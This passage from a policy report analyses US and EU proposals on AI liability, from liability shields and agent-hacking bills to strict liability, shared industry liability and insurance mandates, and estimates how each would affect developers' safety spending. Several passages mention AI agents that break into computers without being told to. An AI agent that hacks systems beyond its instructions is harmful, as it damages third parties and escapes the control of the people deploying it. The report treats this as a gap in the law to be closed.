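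One argument for limiting liability is that open-ended liability would stop companies from building useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that new liability rules would set back American AI and the economy. Liability can drive companies away, as it did when suppliers of materials for medical implants withdrew, and Congress capped nuclear liability in the Price-Anderson Act because private companies were reluctant to build reactors. Frontier AI looks different, since investors have put enormous sums into it without a liability cap. A liability shield might still matter for small developers or for uses that earn little and could harm many people.

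Courts may also understand AI too poorly to judge what a careful developer would have done. A jury might punish a sensible decision, or excuse a terrible one because the company's experts were more persuasive. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University disagreed, calling the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He seems right that courts have learned to handle unfamiliar technologies before, but that took many cases, and a catastrophe may not leave time for them.

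A liability shield also doesn't remove the need for technical judgment. Under SB 3444, a court would still have to decide whether the developer had been reckless, and under Ball's framework an official would have to judge the certifiers. Under strict liability, a court wouldn't have to decide whether the developer had been reckless, but it would still have to decide what harm the model caused.

### The dispute over a federal shield

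In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused AI companies of asking the government to take over their liability. He complained that they had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then asked for a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people." He said the companies had to take responsibility for themselves and could slow down whenever they wanted.

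Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the pace of progress, and suggested that they would need the US government's help to coordinate globally and make safety standards legally binding. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that governments should put guardrails around the technology. In Pringle's account, neither request was for protection from victims' lawsuits.

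The companies may have asked for more in private. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at the September hearing that they had lobbied for an antitrust exemption. Such an exemption would let competitors agree to slow down or share safety work without risking lawsuits for acting as a cartel, but it wouldn't reduce what they owed the victims of a disaster. Where developers skimp on safety because they are racing, the exemption could increase safety spending, whereas a liability shield would do nothing about the race. Hawley fears that developers would use the exemption to collude.

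Bessent's accusation fits OpenAI's position in Illinois that April better than it fits anything in Amodei's essay. It fits Anthropic poorly, because Anthropic had publicly opposed the Illinois liability shield.

The federal government had also been less hostile to limits on liability. The Fulcrum describes an earlier federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits. By September, Bessent was telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

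Rejecting a liability shield only leaves existing law in place, and that law may not cover the cases that worry people most. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks into a computer without being told to. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, relays a warning from Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed near-miss damages. Weil said that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he calls for three changes to make companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

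In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm. It didn't say what would happen if they refused. Eastland notes that existing laws may not be strong enough for the government to hold the makers of AI agents accountable, so a company's lawyers could reasonably discount the threat.

### Bills about AI agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. The most detailed description is in a Chinese-language report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that requires intent. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable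 if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, but the senators' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, described it only as announced.

The bill applies a negligence rule to developers, so it shares the usual weakness that courts reward precautions they can observe. Without the words "should have known," a developer could protect itself by never testing whether its agents can hack. The bill does not address other dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon.

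Murphy wants executives to face prison in some cases, and these criminal penalties could matter more than the damages. Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, but it doesn't protect an executive from prison, which is also hard to insure against. The threat of prison might therefore change behavior at a company that no realistic damages award would influence. However, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular executive failed to adopt reasonable safeguards, which may be difficult when hundreds of people worked on the model.

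Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability.

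Strict liability makes good sense for harm to third parties. If somebody else's agent attacks a bank and a customer loses access to her account, she never chose the agent and couldn't have demanded a safer one.

How much the draft CLAIM Act would add to safety spending depends on how often victims win now and on how much developers can pay. Suppose it raised victims' chance of winning after a catastrophe from 20% to 80%. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would raise its yearly safety spending from $69 million to $139 million. One that could pay only $10 billion would raise its spending from nothing to about $24 million. The act would therefore increase safety spending most among developers with the most money.

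### Treating AI as a product

Hawley also introduced the *AI LEAD Act* with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September 2025. The bill covers nearly all AI software and would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in designing the system or warning about its dangers, or if the system didn't live up to an express promise. It would also be strictly liable for a system in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way. The bill doesn't cap damages, and the harms it covers include financial loss and emotional distress as well as injury and property damage.

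Under the bill's strict liability provision, a victim has to show that the system was defective as well as that it caused harm. To claim that a developer designed its system carelessly, a victim would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That could be nearly impossible for a frontier model, whose behavior comes from training that even its developer doesn't fully understand. The bill helps victims by letting courts infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, and by not requiring proof of an alternative design when the existing one is "manifestly unreasonable". It also counts unexpected skills and behaviors as part of the design, so a developer couldn't easily argue that it never designed the model to do what it did.

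The bill may affect safety spending most by settling whether AI is a product. In the running example, a law that cut the chance of dismissal from 80% to 50% would more than double the safety budget of a developer able to pay the damages, even if the damages stayed the same. But Congress can't remove constitutional defenses, so OpenAI could still argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' conversations.

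If a system did not comply with an applicable product safety law, the bill would treat it as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. Compliance would count in the developer's favor but would not guarantee that the developer won. If courts decided that SB 53 was such a law, a violation that carries a $1 million penalty in California could settle whether the system was defective, which would be the main question in a lawsuit worth billions.

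The bill also has an unusual rule for cases where victims can't sue the developer because it is bankrupt or outside the court's reach. The business that deployed the system can then be liable instead. The developer with $10 billion, for example, has models that cause $450 million a year in expected harm that it will never pay for. If its customers had to cover that harm and understood the danger, they would pay $450 million a year less for its models. The developer could win that money back by becoming safer, so it would spend $150 million a year on safety instead of $35 million. In practice, many customers would underestimate the risk or would be bankrupt too. The rule also can't help when the harm comes from criminals or from the developer's own tests, as in the Hugging Face hack.

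Durbin argued that lawsuits "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The bill's findings also state that it would give developers more certainty. Its drafters agree with supporters of liability shields that the present law is too unpredictable, but they reach the opposite conclusion about what should replace it.

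Europe is further along. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI systems, and is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Victims have to prove only that the product was defective and caused their harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the technology is so complex that either would be excessively difficult to prove. The revised directive also drops a provision that let member states cap a company's total liability for identical products with the same defect at €70 million or more.

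The directive should give AI companies a noticeably stronger reason to prevent ordinary injuries, because the presumptions make companies more likely to pay for them. Its effect on catastrophic risks is probably smaller. Only individuals can claim, and they can't recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the directive wouldn't cover much of the damage from an attack on a power grid. Manufacturers can also normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defense covers the kind of danger that frontier safety research is supposed to find, and a developer whose research revealed a new danger would weaken its own defense.

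### Strict liability for catastrophes

Some state proposals would apply the strictest liability rule only to catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has written a model bill for state legislatures that treats frontier development as an ultra-hazardous activity when an AI model causes such harm. The developer would be strictly liable for all of the harm, even if the model acted on its own, and victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. The bill would impose no liability on ordinary software companies, university researchers or users. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would also increase developers' liability.

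The model bill gives victims their strongest claim after a catastrophe, which is when Illinois's SB 3444 would have given developers their greatest protection. The model bill therefore gives developers an incentive to keep a disaster below the catastrophic threshold. Under it, a developer would spend the full $150 million a year on safety only if it could pay for the whole catastrophe and victims could prove that its model was responsible.

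The Future of Life Institute has also written a product-liability bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), which lists factors for deciding whether a frontier model is defective. According to its findings, courts have applied older product law inconsistently to software, which leaves developers without clear incentives in advance. The bill would probably help more with common harms, where courts can compare many similar incidents, than with a disaster that has no precedent.

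### A federal duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would widen some duties for AI developers and remove others. They want developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

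A duty of care affects safety spending only if somebody can enforce it. If victims could sue for breaches, the bill would create a national negligence rule for catastrophes. If only the government could enforce the duty, it would work more like a civil penalty, and its effect would depend on the size of the penalty and the chance of detection. The bill's override of state laws matters just as much. Removing SB 53 and similar laws would eliminate only small penalties but might end the reports and audits that help victims prove carelessness. If the override also reached ordinary negligence claims under state law, the bill could reduce the total legal threat to developers even though its duty of care appears to increase it.

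The power to block a release could be stronger than liability or fines, because it works on developers that can't pay for a catastrophe. The developer in the running example earns $170 million a year before safety costs and has $10 billion, too little to cover a $100 billion catastrophe. With liability alone, it spends $35 million on safety and keeps $85 million after expected damages. If it had to spend $150 million on safety before releasing its models, it would still earn about $15 million, so it would comply. But regulators would need to be able to tell whether a model is safe, and the developer might persuade them to approve an unsafe one.

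Another discussion draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on AI developers and on companies that deploy AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft would override certain state AI rules while letting states pass more protective ones. The firm also thinks the draft may leave substantial room for general consumer-protection law. Developers who want one predictable national rule might therefore not get it.

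### Making the industry share the bill

Two academic proposals address the possibility that a frontier developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe it caused. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would have to pay whatever damages the responsible developer couldn't. He modeled it on the associations through which American insurers pay the customers of a bankrupt competitor. Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed, with its computing power, model size and AI revenue as possible proxies.

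Suppose ten developers like the one in the running example each have $20 billion. One causes a $100 billion catastrophe and pays $20 billion, and the other nine share the remaining $80 billion. If the nine pay equal shares, as nuclear operators do, each developer still spends $69 million a year on safety, the same as it would without the cost-sharing scheme, unless the developers manage to police one another.

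If the shares follow each developer's actual risk, halving that risk roughly halves what the developer owes for its competitors' disasters. Each developer then spends about $145 million a year, nearly the $150 million that is best for society, without anyone having to inspect a competitor. But the measures Friedman suggests for setting shares don't include safety spending. A developer could lower its share by training a smaller model, which might reduce risk, but not by testing a large one more thoroughly. With his formula, safety budgets might stay close to $69 million.

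The incentive also depends on when the others start paying. Friedman prefers to make the responsible developer use up all its money first, but he worries that bankrupting it could destroy valuable safety research or hand its staff and technology to less scrupulous competitors. He therefore considers making the others pay once the bill passes a fixed amount. If that amount were $10 billion and the others paid equal shares, a developer with $20 billion would have only half its money at stake and would cut its safety spending to $35 million. Friedman also suggests requiring the developer to repay the others over time, which would restore much of what it had at stake.

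He expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on standards and forming mutual insurance companies, and he would add an antitrust exemption if necessary. He concedes that the scheme would achieve little if courts rarely hold developers liable, because developers would then have few unpaid damages to share.

Trout would instead require a few major developers to carry insurance, only for catastrophes that insurers normally exclude. The mandate would encourage them to form a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, and would bar them from using their own captive insurers to meet the requirement. He thinks a broad mandate with low limits would be worse, because customers and ordinary liability already push companies to prevent small, familiar harms. The mandate would suit strict liability and also a rule that places all liability on one company, as nuclear law does.

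In the running example, $20 billion of cover raised the smaller developer's safety spending to around $90 million a year, but only because the premium followed its real risk. Trout argues that alternatives such as Friedman's and Ball's seem to needlessly recreate what insurance already offers, since insurance is a mature industry that governments know how to regulate. That maturity helps less with a risk that no insurer has priced before. Insurance and Friedman's scheme could also work together, because Friedman would have insurance pay first and the other developers pay only what remained.

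### The proposals compared

The predictions below assume that victims can prove which model harmed them.

| Proposal | Who pays, and for what | Limits and conditions | Likely effect on safety spending | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developer, for mass harm it causes intentionally or recklessly | No liability otherwise, if it publishes safety reports | Large fall | Back in committee since May |
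| RISE Act | Professional, for errors made using AI | Developer must disclose how its system works and not be reckless | Little change if professionals can judge the product | Introduced, not passed |
| Ball's certification | Developer, except for customers' misuse if certified | Voluntary; private certifiers under government oversight | Rise with strict certifiers, fall with lax ones | Academic proposal |
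| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators, for hacking by agents | Developer must lack reasonable safeguards; criminal penalties possible | Rise, for hacking risks only | Announced in October |
| CLAIM Act | Developer, for harm its agents do to third parties | Applies even if it took reasonable care | Large rise at rich developers, small at others | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, or sometimes the business using the system, for most harms | No cap; victim must prove carelessness, a defect or a broken promise | Rise, mostly by making liability likelier | Introduced, not passed |
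| Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill | Frontier developer, for all catastrophic harm | No need to prove a defect | Large rise at rich developers, small at others | Model text for states |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer, for harm to individuals from defects | No EU cap; defense for undiscoverable defects | Rise for ordinary harms, smaller for catastrophes | Due to apply from December 9 |
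| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Unsettled; developer has a duty to prevent catastrophes | Government can block releases; overrides state AI laws | Rise if regulators use the power well | Under negotiation in September |
| Friedman's shared liability | Other developers, for damages the responsible one can't pay | Shares depend on estimated risk | Large rise only if shares reflect actual safety | Academic proposal |
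| Trout's insurance mandate | Specialized insurer, for catastrophes | Developers' own captives don't count | Rise if premiums reflect actual safety | Academic proposal |
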